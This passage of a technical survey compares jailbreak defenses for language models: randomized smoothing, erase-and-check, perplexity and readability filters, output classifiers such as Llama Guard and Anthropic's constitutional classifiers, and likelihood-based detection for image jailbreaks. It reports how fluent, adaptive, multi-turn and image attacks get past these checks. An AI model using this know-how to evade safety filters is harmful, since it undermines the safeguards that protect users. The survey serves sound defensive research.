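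Real suffixes don't have such a sharp breaking point. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in GCG suffixes for Llama 2 and found that the success rate declined gradually. For swaps it roughly followed

$$\text{ASR}(k) = 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which gives about 4 percent after six changes and never drops below 1.3 percent. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still works with a probability of at most ε once $k$ or more characters have changed. With $k$ = 6 and ε = 0.05, they conclude that ten copies are typically enough to guarantee 95 percent protection.

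This guarantee still depends on measurements of a known attack, and it takes ε from an average over many suffixes. An average of 5 percent could mean that every suffix survives 5 percent of the edits, in which case voting will stop nearly all attacks, or that 5 percent of the suffixes survive every edit, in which case voting will stop none of those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, and they tested only models with seven billion parameters.

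#### The price for ordinary prompts

SmoothLLM took 3.3 to 4.4 seconds per prompt with two to ten copies, while GCG needed about 90 minutes to make one suffix on the faster of the two graphics processors in the test. Robey and colleagues conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker. That is true when comparing one attack with one defended prompt, but an operator has to defend every prompt. In the service with a million prompts, running ten copies of each would add nine million model runs. GCG uses about 256,000 runs to make a suffix, and attackers can reuse a suffix that works on many requests.

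The edits also worsen the answers honest users get, because the model is responding to a prompt full of typing errors. Robey and colleagues tested this with 5 percent of the characters altered and 20 copies. Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent with patches and to 64.3 percent with swaps. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent, and swaps removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four possible answers each, swaps lowered the score from 33.8 to 24.8 percent, which is no better than chance, although Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores as particularly close.

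They also tried a variant that answers the unaltered prompt when the vote indicates no jailbreak. It followed harmless instructions as accurately as the undefended model. But as they describe it, the model would also answer the original attacked prompt after refusing its altered copies, which is hard to reconcile with the low attack success rates they report.

### Deleting tokens until only the request is left

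Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, a defense with a firmer guarantee. It uses a safety filter, a separate model that labels text as harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, erase-and-check flags the prompt.

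Suppose an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request and $d$ is 20. After 15 deletions, exactly the original request is left. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the suffix was. Writing $h(P)$ = 1 when the filter labels a request $P$ harmful and $E$ for the result of the whole procedure,

$$E(P + s) \ge h(P) \quad \text{for every suffix } s \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

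Deletion doesn't depend on the suffix being fragile, so it covers readable suffixes as well as gibberish. Kumar and colleagues could also calculate the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks, because it equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. That rate was 92 percent when Llama 2 was the filter and 100 percent for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task and tested on 120 requests. Deletion restores the filter's unattacked behaviour, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss even without a suffix.

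The guarantee also covers only suffixes of up to $d$ tokens. Kumar and colleagues extended it to a block of text inserted anywhere in the prompt and to single tokens scattered through it, but these cases require checking many more shortened versions of the prompt. For a 100-token prompt with $d$ = 20, the suffix case requires 20 versions, an inserted block about 2,000, and scattered tokens more than 10²⁰. Even with a limit of six scattered tokens, checking a prompt with DistilBERT took 28 seconds.

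Every additional check is another chance of a false alarm. Shortening a harmless prompt can make it look harmful, as when "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. In the suffix case, 97 percent of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 as the filter and 98 percent with DistilBERT. In the service with a million prompts, these rates would still produce 20,000 to 30,000 false alarms.

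Faster versions of the method give up the guarantee. One checks only a random 30 percent of the shortened prompts. In tests, it detected more than 90 percent of attacks with 20-token suffixes that GCG had optimized to evade DistilBERT, and took less than 0.03 seconds. A 30 percent sample includes the prompt with exactly the suffix removed only 30 percent of the time, so most of the detections must have come from prompts that still contained part of the suffix. This is further evidence that a suffix usually stops working once some of it is missing.

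### Later tests on the same attacks

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared these defenses on the same GCG attacks. They also measured how accurately the defended models followed harmless instructions with precise requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase.

| Defense | GCG success, Vicuna | Instruction accuracy, Vicuna | GCG success, Qwen2.5 | Instruction accuracy, Qwen2.5 |
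|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 61.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 37.7% | 0% | 61.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 31.3% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 35.4% | 2.4% | 56.2% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check harm normal use far more here than in the original tests, cutting instruction accuracy by about half. Erase-and-check never changes the prompt that the model answers, so its loss presumably comes from rejecting harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues found that it rejected only 2 or 3 percent of harmless prompts, but theirs all came from ChatGPT, and they had trained DistilBERT on similar ones. The much larger loss in the later test suggests that the original false positive rates don't carry over to more varied prompts.

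The last two defenses in the table avoid most of the loss by rewording the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random characters with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. DR-Smoothing, from Lin and colleagues, damages each copy at random and then rewords it into normal text. In one of their examples, the model did not follow the lowercase requirement when given the damaged prompt, but did after the rewording. With ten copies, DR-Smoothing took 7.7 seconds per prompt, versus 0.7 for the undefended model.

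Against GCG alone, altering the prompt does not improve on the perplexity filter, which stopped every attack in the comparison and barely affected the answers. Altering the prompt is worth the extra computation only if it also stops attacks that the filter can't detect.

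## What is left of text filtering when the attack reads like ordinary prose?

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can optimize a suffix for fluency as well as for the target answer. Jain and colleagues tested this with the optimizer available in 2023. The more weight the search put on low perplexity, the less often the suffixes worked, until they did worse than harmful requests with no suffix. When the suffixes had lost nearly all their effect, almost all of them passed the plain filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed one.

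In a further test with suffixes of three lengths, 17 to 32 percent still passed the windowed filter, and 32 to 52 percent worked on the model. The length that worked most often also passed most often. If the two outcomes were independent, about one in six attempts at that length would have both passed the filter and worked. The true share is probably lower, because more fluent suffixes tended to be less effective.

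Jain and colleagues asked whether better optimizers could get past perplexity filters, and later ones did. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported suffixes with a perplexity of 12, while ordinary user prompts had a median of 126. A threshold strict enough to bring the attack's success below even 60 percent would therefore have flagged over 90 percent of ordinary prompts. Work through 2026 confirms the weakness. For example, Li and Liu found in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) that a filter set at a perplexity of 1,000 cut GCG's success from 64.7 to 1 percent but a fluent attack's only from 76.9 to 76 percent.

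### What a stricter threshold buys

A suffix can pass a filter without being fluent if the threshold is lenient. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters, using five attacks, ten open models and 300 harmful requests. Their filter, which needs no neural network, scores each token by how often it follows the previous one in a very large collection of text, and rejects a prompt if any eight-token stretch is too improbable. They set the threshold so that 99.9 percent of ordinary text would pass.

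This filter stopped practically all the suffixes from GCG and from the strongest attack in the comparison when the attackers ignored it. When they took it into account, the strongest attack still succeeded on 82 percent of requests, down from 89 percent without a filter, and GCG on 24 percent, down from 28. Three attacks designed to produce fluent text lost even less, but they had averaged only 10 to 22 percent without the filter. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the early test by Jain and colleagues had created a false sense of security.

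A stricter threshold stops more attacks. When the filter let through only 95 percent of ordinary text, the strongest attack could hardly exceed a 25 percent success rate on Llama 2. In the service with a million prompts, that threshold would cause roughly 50,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. People who write in other languages would get many more of them than people who write in English. Even at the lenient setting, the filter rejected 69 percent of the test requests in Finnish and 29 percent in German, but only 0.3 percent in English.

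Boreiko and colleagues also tried the usual kind of filter, with Llama 2 itself as the scoring model. The strongest attack succeeded 62 percent of the time against either filter, down from 90 percent without one, but getting past the Llama 2 filter took four to five times as much computation. Jain and colleagues would count that extra computation as protection, because they regard computation as the attacker's real constraint. Boreiko and colleagues call it security by obscurity, because the working suffixes still exist and are only harder to find.

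### An audit with readable jailbreaks

All of these attacks came out of a search. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, instead used 100 prompts collected from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, or written by the auditors. The prompts were fluent requests that used devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and nobody had tuned them against a filter. Before looking at the results, the auditors wrote down what each of six defenses assumes about an attack and what results they expected if that assumption was false. For the perplexity filter, they predicted almost no detections at any threshold.

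The filter scored text in 10-token windows and flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 successful jailbreaks. The records cover the same 100 prompts across six open models and five thresholds, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. About 69 jailbreaks succeeded per threshold, and Granite 4.1 accounted for three quarters of them. The auditors didn't measure how many harmless prompts the filter would flag.

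The average attack success rate was 11.5 percent, compared with 13.3 percent without a defense. Perplexity filtering can't have caused this small drop, since no record scored above a threshold. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 other records, which may explain part of the drop.

The filter was working correctly, because a role-play prompt written in ordinary sentences is about as predictable as any other prose, whatever the request. Alon and Kamfonas had already acknowledged this limit. The auditors therefore call the result a deployment failure rather than a design failure. An operator can rely on the filter to catch gibberish, which it was built to do, but not to stop jailbreaks in general.

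Defenses that alter the prompt did no better on the same 100 prompts:

| Defense | Average success, six models | Largest rise on one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 14 points |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 11 points |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 12 points |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 8 points |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 5 points |

Rewording a prompt is meant to preserve its meaning, so it also preserves these attacks, which are carried by the meaning. Erase-and-check fails because these prompts have no suffix to remove, and the attack success rate was the same whether the defense deleted up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the tokens. Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words and has the model fill them in, which tends to restore the original scenario. It cut the success rate from 56 to 28 percent on Granite 4.1, but the rate rose from 24 to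 36 percent on Phi-4.

The auditors warn that a defense can make a model less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24 to 38 percent with SmoothLLM. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the table covers 30 combinations of model and defense, with no correction for multiple comparisons, so one result of this size would not be surprising even if SmoothLLM had no effect.

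### Likely text can still look odd

Text can have low perplexity without being readable. Alon and Kamfonas found that a row of exclamation marks has low perplexity. A passage can also have low perplexity if each word plausibly follows the last, even if the whole makes no sense. A person would notice this at once, and a language model asked to assess the text might too.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, built a filter that uses GPT-4o to rate a text's readability from 0 to 5. They compared it with a perplexity filter on jailbreak text from an earlier attack that produces high-probability but odd-looking strings. When both filters were set to catch 80 percent of the attack text, the perplexity filter flagged 99 percent of normal prompts and the readability filter flagged 5 percent.

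The judge's advantage shrank when the team generated attack text that was also readable. The judge then had to flag 25 percent of normal prompts to catch the same share of attacks. For documents that an attacker plants where an AI system will retrieve them, its false positive rate rose from 0 to 63 percent, compared with 17 percent for the perplexity filter. A readability judge therefore extends text filtering to strings that have low perplexity but read strangely, but it has the same limit as the perplexity filter because harmful text can also be readable.

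Even the 5 percent rate would mean 50,000 false alarms in the million-prompt service, each after a call to a large model.

### Judging the answer instead of the wording

A filter can instead check the request in a prompt or the content of the model's reply. The audit provides some evidence for checking replies. The auditors used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a version of Meta's safety classifier, to decide which responses counted as jailbreaks, so an operator who had run the same classifier with the same instructions on each response could have blocked all 346 successful jailbreaks. This evidence is partly circular because the auditors would have missed any harmful response that Llama Guard missed, though people did check a sample of its labels.

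Li and Liu tested the idea directly on 13 open models. They allowed eight attempts per request, counted a request as answered if any attempt worked, and averaged the results over the models:

| Type of suffix | No defense | Perplexity filter on prompts | Llama-Guard-3-8B on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Fluent | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

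The perplexity filter missed the random characters because their perplexity averaged 871, below its threshold of 1,000. Llama Guard blocked 52 to 56 percent of responses for all three suffix types, so the style of the suffix made little difference. Running both defenses together cut GCG's success rate to 1 percent or less but left the rate for fluent suffixes at about 17 percent, the same as with Llama Guard alone.

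The fluent suffixes remained the most successful even after the output check. Li and Liu attribute this to the suffixes' variety. The eight tended to fail on different requests, so an attacker who tried them all was more likely to find one that worked.

Filtering also worked less well on Qwen2.5-72B than the averages suggest, reducing the success of the fluent suffixes only from 37.9 to 30.4 percent. One possible reason is that the success measure counted answers that complied and stayed on topic, regardless of how harmful they were. Some of the remaining answers may have been too vague or harmless for Llama Guard to flag. If so, the figures after filtering overstate the danger, but Li and Liu don't separate these answers from harmful ones that Llama Guard missed.

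### What trained classifiers cost

Llama Guard is one of many classifiers that developers have trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Some read only prompts, which saves the compute of generating an answer to a blocked request, and others also read responses. Recent measurements of their false-alarm rates vary widely.

In the November comparison in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, PromptGuard 0.6 percent, the new GuardrailAgent system 1.6 percent and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2 percent. In the million-prompt service, that would mean 1,000 to 22,000 false alarms. Fewer false alarms did not necessarily mean a better system. With ChatGLM3 as the protected model, GuardrailAgent detected 94 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 72 percent for the strongest competing defense.

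*BELLS-O* (2026) reports much worse trade-offs on two sets of jailbreak prompts. PIGuard and two versions of Prompt Guard detected less than 7 percent of the attacks. LLM Guard detected 52 percent and Lakera Guard 92 percent, but these two also flagged between 41 and 64 percent of the harmless prompts in the same sets. A classifier that flags so many of both may be reacting to something they share, such as their format, rather than to harm. The choice of harmless prompts can evidently change a false positive rate from a fraction of a percent to about 50 percent.

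Speed is less of an obstacle. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter classifier that takes about 25 milliseconds per input on a data-center graphics processor when run in batches of 50. It detected 96.7 percent of the attacks in the standard WildJailbreak collection. Long inputs take more time. PIGuard needed about 30 milliseconds per prompt on five of the datasets in *BELLS-O* and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long jailbreaks.

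Attackers can also split a harmful request into innocent-looking messages. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a monitor that scored the conversation after each of four turns. It raised an alarm in only 12 percent of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak, and in 15 percent of those that did not. Half of the scores came from simple keyword matching, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained classifier could do, but it shows that a crude check for meaning is not enough.

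#### Anthropic's classifiers in production

The most detailed figures on added refusals and running costs come from Anthropic, which protects its Claude models with classifiers trained to recognise requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

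Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with ones that read the response together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless until one knows the question. They then cut the cost by working in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which takes the numbers that the protected model has already computed internally while processing each token and turns them into a probability of harm:

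$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of internal values at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In use, the system averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd token can't stop an answer. Such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than a small separate language model.

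If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers blocked nothing, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. In the million-prompt service, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The probe flags nearly as much traffic as the plain perplexity filter did in Jain and colleagues' test, but most of its flags don't lead to a refusal. The false refusal rate is at most 0.05 percent, and presumably lower, since some of the 500 refusals would be correct.

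The system needs 3.5 percent as much compute as its predecessor. If that predecessor still added about 24 percent to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds roughly 1 percent.

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past the new system. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. The new system's rate is lower, but one vulnerability is too few to establish how much lower, and attacks that extracted less did not count. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid program, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks that worked across the test questions on an intermediate version.

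The low refusal rate depends on the classifier's narrow subject. Few people ask Claude about anything close to chemical or nuclear weapons, so a classifier for those topics receives few harmless prompts that it could mistake for harmful ones. Harmless questions about medicines, computer security or crime are much more common, so a classifier that also covered those subjects would have many more chances to refuse an honest user.

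## Why does a perplexity filter have no equally strong counterpart for pixels?

A perplexity filter for images existed six years before GCG. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) scored pictures with a model that predicts one colour value after another, and the scores dropped when an attack had made barely visible changes to a picture. Other researchers later broke PixelDefend with attacks designed against it. But even when attackers don't adapt to the filter, likelihood is a weaker signal for images, because harmless pictures vary greatly in how predictable they are. Attackers who do adapt also have far more freedom with pixels than with words.

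### How PixelDefend scores a picture

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, which works like a language model for images. It goes through the picture row by row and estimates how likely each of the 256 possible settings of the next colour value is, given all the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives the likelihood of the picture $X$:

$$p(X) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

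This is the same product that underlies perplexity, with colour values in place of tokens. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(X) = -\frac{\log p(X)}{I \times J \times K \times \log 2}$$

Here $I$ and $J$ are the picture's height and width in pixels, and $K$ is the number of colour channels. The result is the average surprisal of a colour value in bits, and the perplexity is 2 raised to that power. If the model assigned equal probability to all 256 values everywhere, the result would be 8 bits.

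Song and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values, so a rise of only 0.01 bits per dimension makes the whole picture almost two billion times less likely.

To decide whether a score is suspicious, PixelDefend ranks the new picture among the $N$ pictures that PixelCNN was trained on. If $T$ of them are at most as likely as the new one, the p-value is

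$$p = \frac{T + 1}{N + 1}$$

For example, if 499 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 are at most as likely as the new picture, its p-value is about 1 percent. An operator who flags everything below 1 percent should flag about 1 percent of harmless pictures. The operator can therefore set the false positive rate in advance, which the text filters allowed only if somebody first measured harmless prompts. The rate holds only if the harmless pictures resemble the training pictures. That was nearly true for CIFAR-10's own test pictures, but chatbot users also upload screenshots, scanned letters and charts.

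The team then attacked an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PixelCNN assigned systematically lower likelihoods to the altered pictures than to the originals, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Detection worked best against attacks that made larger changes. It was weaker, but still better than chance, against two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

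### Noise that does no harm

Song and colleagues also added random noise to the pictures, again changing each pixel value by at most 8. The noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92 to 87 percent, whereas the strongest attacks reduced it to zero. Yet the noise also lowered the pictures' likelihood, and it was among the easier cases for PixelDefend to detect. The detector therefore responds to a disturbance in the pixels whether or not it would mislead a model.

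Random typing errors also raise perplexity, but most benign prompts contain few of them. Almost every photograph contains sensor noise, and JPEG compression adds small errors. A model trained on photographs learns to treat some noise and compression error as normal. But the amount varies with the camera, the light and the compression setting, so a detector trained mostly on clean pictures may flag a grainy one taken at night.

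Fine detail also makes up a large part of any likelihood score. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) measured this with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The model needed 1.78 bits per dimension to reproduce a CIFAR-10 picture with a typical error of about one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Storing the picture exactly took another 1.97 bits per dimension to correct that invisible error. More than half of the score therefore depends on detail that nobody can see, which helps explain why likelihood reacts to both small attacks and harmless noise.

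### Why ordinary pictures get such different scores

A detector can tolerate some noise if attacks change its score by much more than the score varies among harmless inputs. Gibberish suffixes raise perplexity by that much, because few harmless prompts contain long runs of very unlikely tokens. Scores vary far more among harmless pictures than among harmless prompts.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated the likelihood of 50,000 ordinary test photographs from the ImageNet collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and converted to greyscale. The most likely picture was about 10^14,000 times as likely as the least likely one, an average factor of roughly 2,750 per pixel. Likelihood was high for pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds and low for pictures full of dense texture. Higher contrast also lowered the likelihood,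 while brightness had little effect.

Random errors in the model cannot explain this spread, because when Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 pictures, both gave nearly the same likelihood to each picture. Computing time isn't the obstacle, since their method scored all 50,000 test pictures in 12 seconds on one graphics processor.

Likelihood also fails to show whether a picture resembles the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. CIFAR-10's own test pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, which means the model assigned the unfamiliar pictures higher likelihood. The same happened with PixelCNN, the type of model that PixelDefend uses.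 Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

The explanation lies partly in how much the pixel values vary. House-number pictures have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but less variation around them, so they sit near the middle of the range that the model has learned. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the difference in average log-likelihood:

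$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,a_1^2 + 6.5\,a_2^2 + 14.5\,a_3^2\right)$$

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 measure how much more CIFAR-10 varies than SVHN in the three colour channels. The weights $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ come from training, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the distribution that the model starts from. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN images will score at least as high as CIFAR-10 images whatever weights the model learns. It also predicts that making an image greyer will raise its likelihood, which the team confirmed on both datasets.

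Pictures of a single uniform colour scored best, at 0.589 bits per dimension. They are the image equivalent of the row of exclamation marks that Alon and Kamfonas found to have low perplexity. People rarely send such strings, but they often send images with plain backgrounds.

#### A score that mostly measures simplicity

Later work found the same preference in many kinds of model. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by the likelihood that each model gave them and by how small a JPEG file each picture made. For PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts pixels with the same type of network as a language model. DINOv2 mostly disagreed with the other models.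 Lu and colleagues attribute this to its training on much larger pictures.

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found a similar link for photographs of faces, with a 97 percent correlation between likelihood and compressed file size. Blurring a photograph always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

Better training data may not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues retrained iGPT on a single picture, the one to which the original models had assigned the lowest likelihood. The retrained model still assigned higher likelihoods to simple pictures than to complex ones, and its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the fully trained model's. When they corrected Glow's likelihood for the complexity of each picture, the scores still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG file size, although such corrections can help to tell one collection of pictures from another.

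A detector that flags low-likelihood images will therefore tend to flag harmless pictures of foliage, crowds or fabric. An attacker can start from a plain picture, whose likelihood may stay above that of an ordinary photograph even after the attack lowers it. Song and colleagues noted that PixelCNN detects changes that lower the likelihood much more easily than changes that raise it. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well would catch some of the remaining attacks, but also many harmless logos, diagrams and screenshots.

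Windowed scoring keeps a long prompt from diluting the high perplexity of a short suffix, but it helps less with images. A pixel attack usually covers the whole image, leaving no untouched area to dilute its effect. Small patches of harmless images also vary in complexity, just as whole images do.

### Perplexity measured on image tokens

These results all concern likelihood computed from pixels, and most involve no jailbreak. Chameleon, a family of Meta models, allows a closer test. It converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and was trained to predict them one by one, so a filter can compute their perplexity exactly as it would for text. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of attacked prompts with that of harmless equivalents, using 50 ordinary pictures for the image case.

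GCG text raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51. Jailbreak images lowered it by 1.14 or 1.21, depending on how the team made them, so a filter that flags high perplexity would have scored them as less suspicious than ordinary pictures. The search did not optimize for low perplexity or limit how much the pixels could change, yet the images still did not produce the unlikely tokens that make a GCG suffix detectable.

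These are differences between averages, and Rando and colleagues report no detection or false positive rates. The sign of the difference still matters, because lowering the threshold of a high-perplexity filter won't make it work if attacks tend to score below harmless pictures. The text result was less uniform. For suffixes optimized to work on many requests at once, the increase ranged from 0.14 to 3.02, and 0.14 might be too small for a whole-prompt filter to detect.

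### Meeting two conditions at once

In 2023, GCG could not easily find suffixes that both worked on the model and passed a perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues expected image optimizers to meet both conditions easily, writing that in vision an optimizer would "quickly melt through the combined objective".

One reason is the number of choices. Qi and colleagues compared a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with a text of 32 words, because both take up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4. The picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each with 256 settings. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the two totals are

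$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10{,}000^{32} = 10^{128}$$

A perturbation budget reduces the number of pictures but leaves far more than any short text could offer. A budget of 16/255 allows 33 settings for each colour value, including no change:

$$33^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{228{,}579}$$

This slightly overstates the total, since values near 0 or 255 have less room to change. Even a budget of 1/255, with three settings per value, would allow about 10^71,820 pictures. A text would need roughly 57,000 words to have as many combinations as the picture with a budget of 16/255.

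An image attacker benefits from a large number of candidates because the gradient shows how to adjust all 150,528 values together, so the attacker doesn't have to try them one at a time. Without a gradient, more candidates can make a search harder, just as a longer combination lock is harder to open.

A detector takes away little of this freedom because of the geometry of the problem. Near any picture, one direction of change helps the attack most and one affects the detector's score most. If the angle between them is θ, an attacker who avoids changing the detector's score loses only a share cos²θ of a small step's progress. For two random directions among 150,528 pixel values, that share averages 1/150,528, or less than a thousandth of a percent. Real directions aren't random, so the loss may be much larger, but even at an angle of 45 degrees the attacker keeps half of the progress.

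Song and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from similar reasoning. They argued that because the classifier and PixelCNN had been trained separately, the changes that fool one have little to do with the changes that satisfy the other, so an attack on both should be hard to find. But an image has so many pixel values that unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so they hardly interfere. Song and colleagues also found that PixelCNN's likelihood changes so erratically from one picture to the next that a standard gradient method often lowered it when it was supposed to raise it. That hinders one kind of search, but it doesn't show that suitable pictures are rare.

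A suffix gives an attacker much less room than an image to balance attack strength against fluency. In a 20-token suffix, each replacement changes a twentieth of the text, and the most effective tokens are often ones that no ordinary sentence would contain. Adding tokens gives the attacker more choices but also enlarges the search space, and Jain and colleagues point out that a search with a fixed amount of computation may not benefit. In their tests of low-perplexity suffixes, 10 tokens worked better than 20. They note that for images, searching within a larger perturbation budget takes no more computation than searching within a small one.

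### The same attack in words and in pixels

The counting argument implies that image attacks are easier than text attacks. Qi and colleagues found this when they compared the two on MiniGPT-4, giving each search 5,000 rounds and 32 tokens of the model's input. The text search needed about 12 times the computation and still ended with a higher loss.

The answers that the model then gave show a less consistent advantage. The first four columns below give the share of harmful instructions that MiniGPT-4 followed, as judged by people, and the last gives the share of toxic continuations in a separate automated test:

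| Input | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 34.8% |
| Optimized text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 54.8% |
| Optimized picture, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Optimized picture, no budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 66.0% |

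Adversarial images with no limit on pixel changes were more effective than the optimized text in all four categories. The image limited to changes of 16/255 per pixel was much more effective than the text on violence and hostility to humanity, less effective on disinformation, and about as effective on toxic text. On violence, the optimized text made the model less compliant than an ordinary image did. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test used only 40 instructions across the four categories, with ten answers to each.

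Rando and colleagues also compared image attacks on Chameleon with GCG text attacks, and estimate that a successful image attack needed about a third as much computation. The images succeeded on 70 to 71 percent of requests and GCG on 64 percent, but the image figures come from a version of Chameleon in which the team had replaced part of the image processing. On the original model, one type of these images succeeded on 47.5 percent of requests and the other on none. The images also failed almost completely on other models, whereas some GCG suffixes worked on LLaVA. Pixels are therefore a much more convenient target for attackers who have a copy of the exact model than for those who don't.

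The measured advantage of 3 to 12 times is far smaller than Jain and colleagues' estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. Most of that larger gap probably exists because jailbreaking a language model is harder than fooling a classifier, with only a modest part due to the difference between words and pixels. Making a classifier choose the wrong category can take a single gradient calculation, while Qi and colleagues used thousands of rounds to jailbreak a language model through an image.

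Qi and colleagues cautioned that theory doesn't guarantee the advantage of images, and text optimizers have improved since then. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 of them, published between 2019 and 2026, and reports that automated research has found better ones. The strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison had already met both conditions on 82 percent of requests when the threshold was lenient. Filtering still works better for text when attackers don't adapt, because perplexity separates ordinary GCG suffixes from most benign prompts, and no image score has separated jailbreak images from benign pictures as cleanly.

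### Where the other text defenses have their nearest match

The text defenses that alter a prompt also have image versions. Paraphrasing came from image regeneration. Retokenization is more loosely similar to resizing or compressing a picture, since both change what the model receives but keep the content a person would notice.

| Text defense | Nearest image version | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
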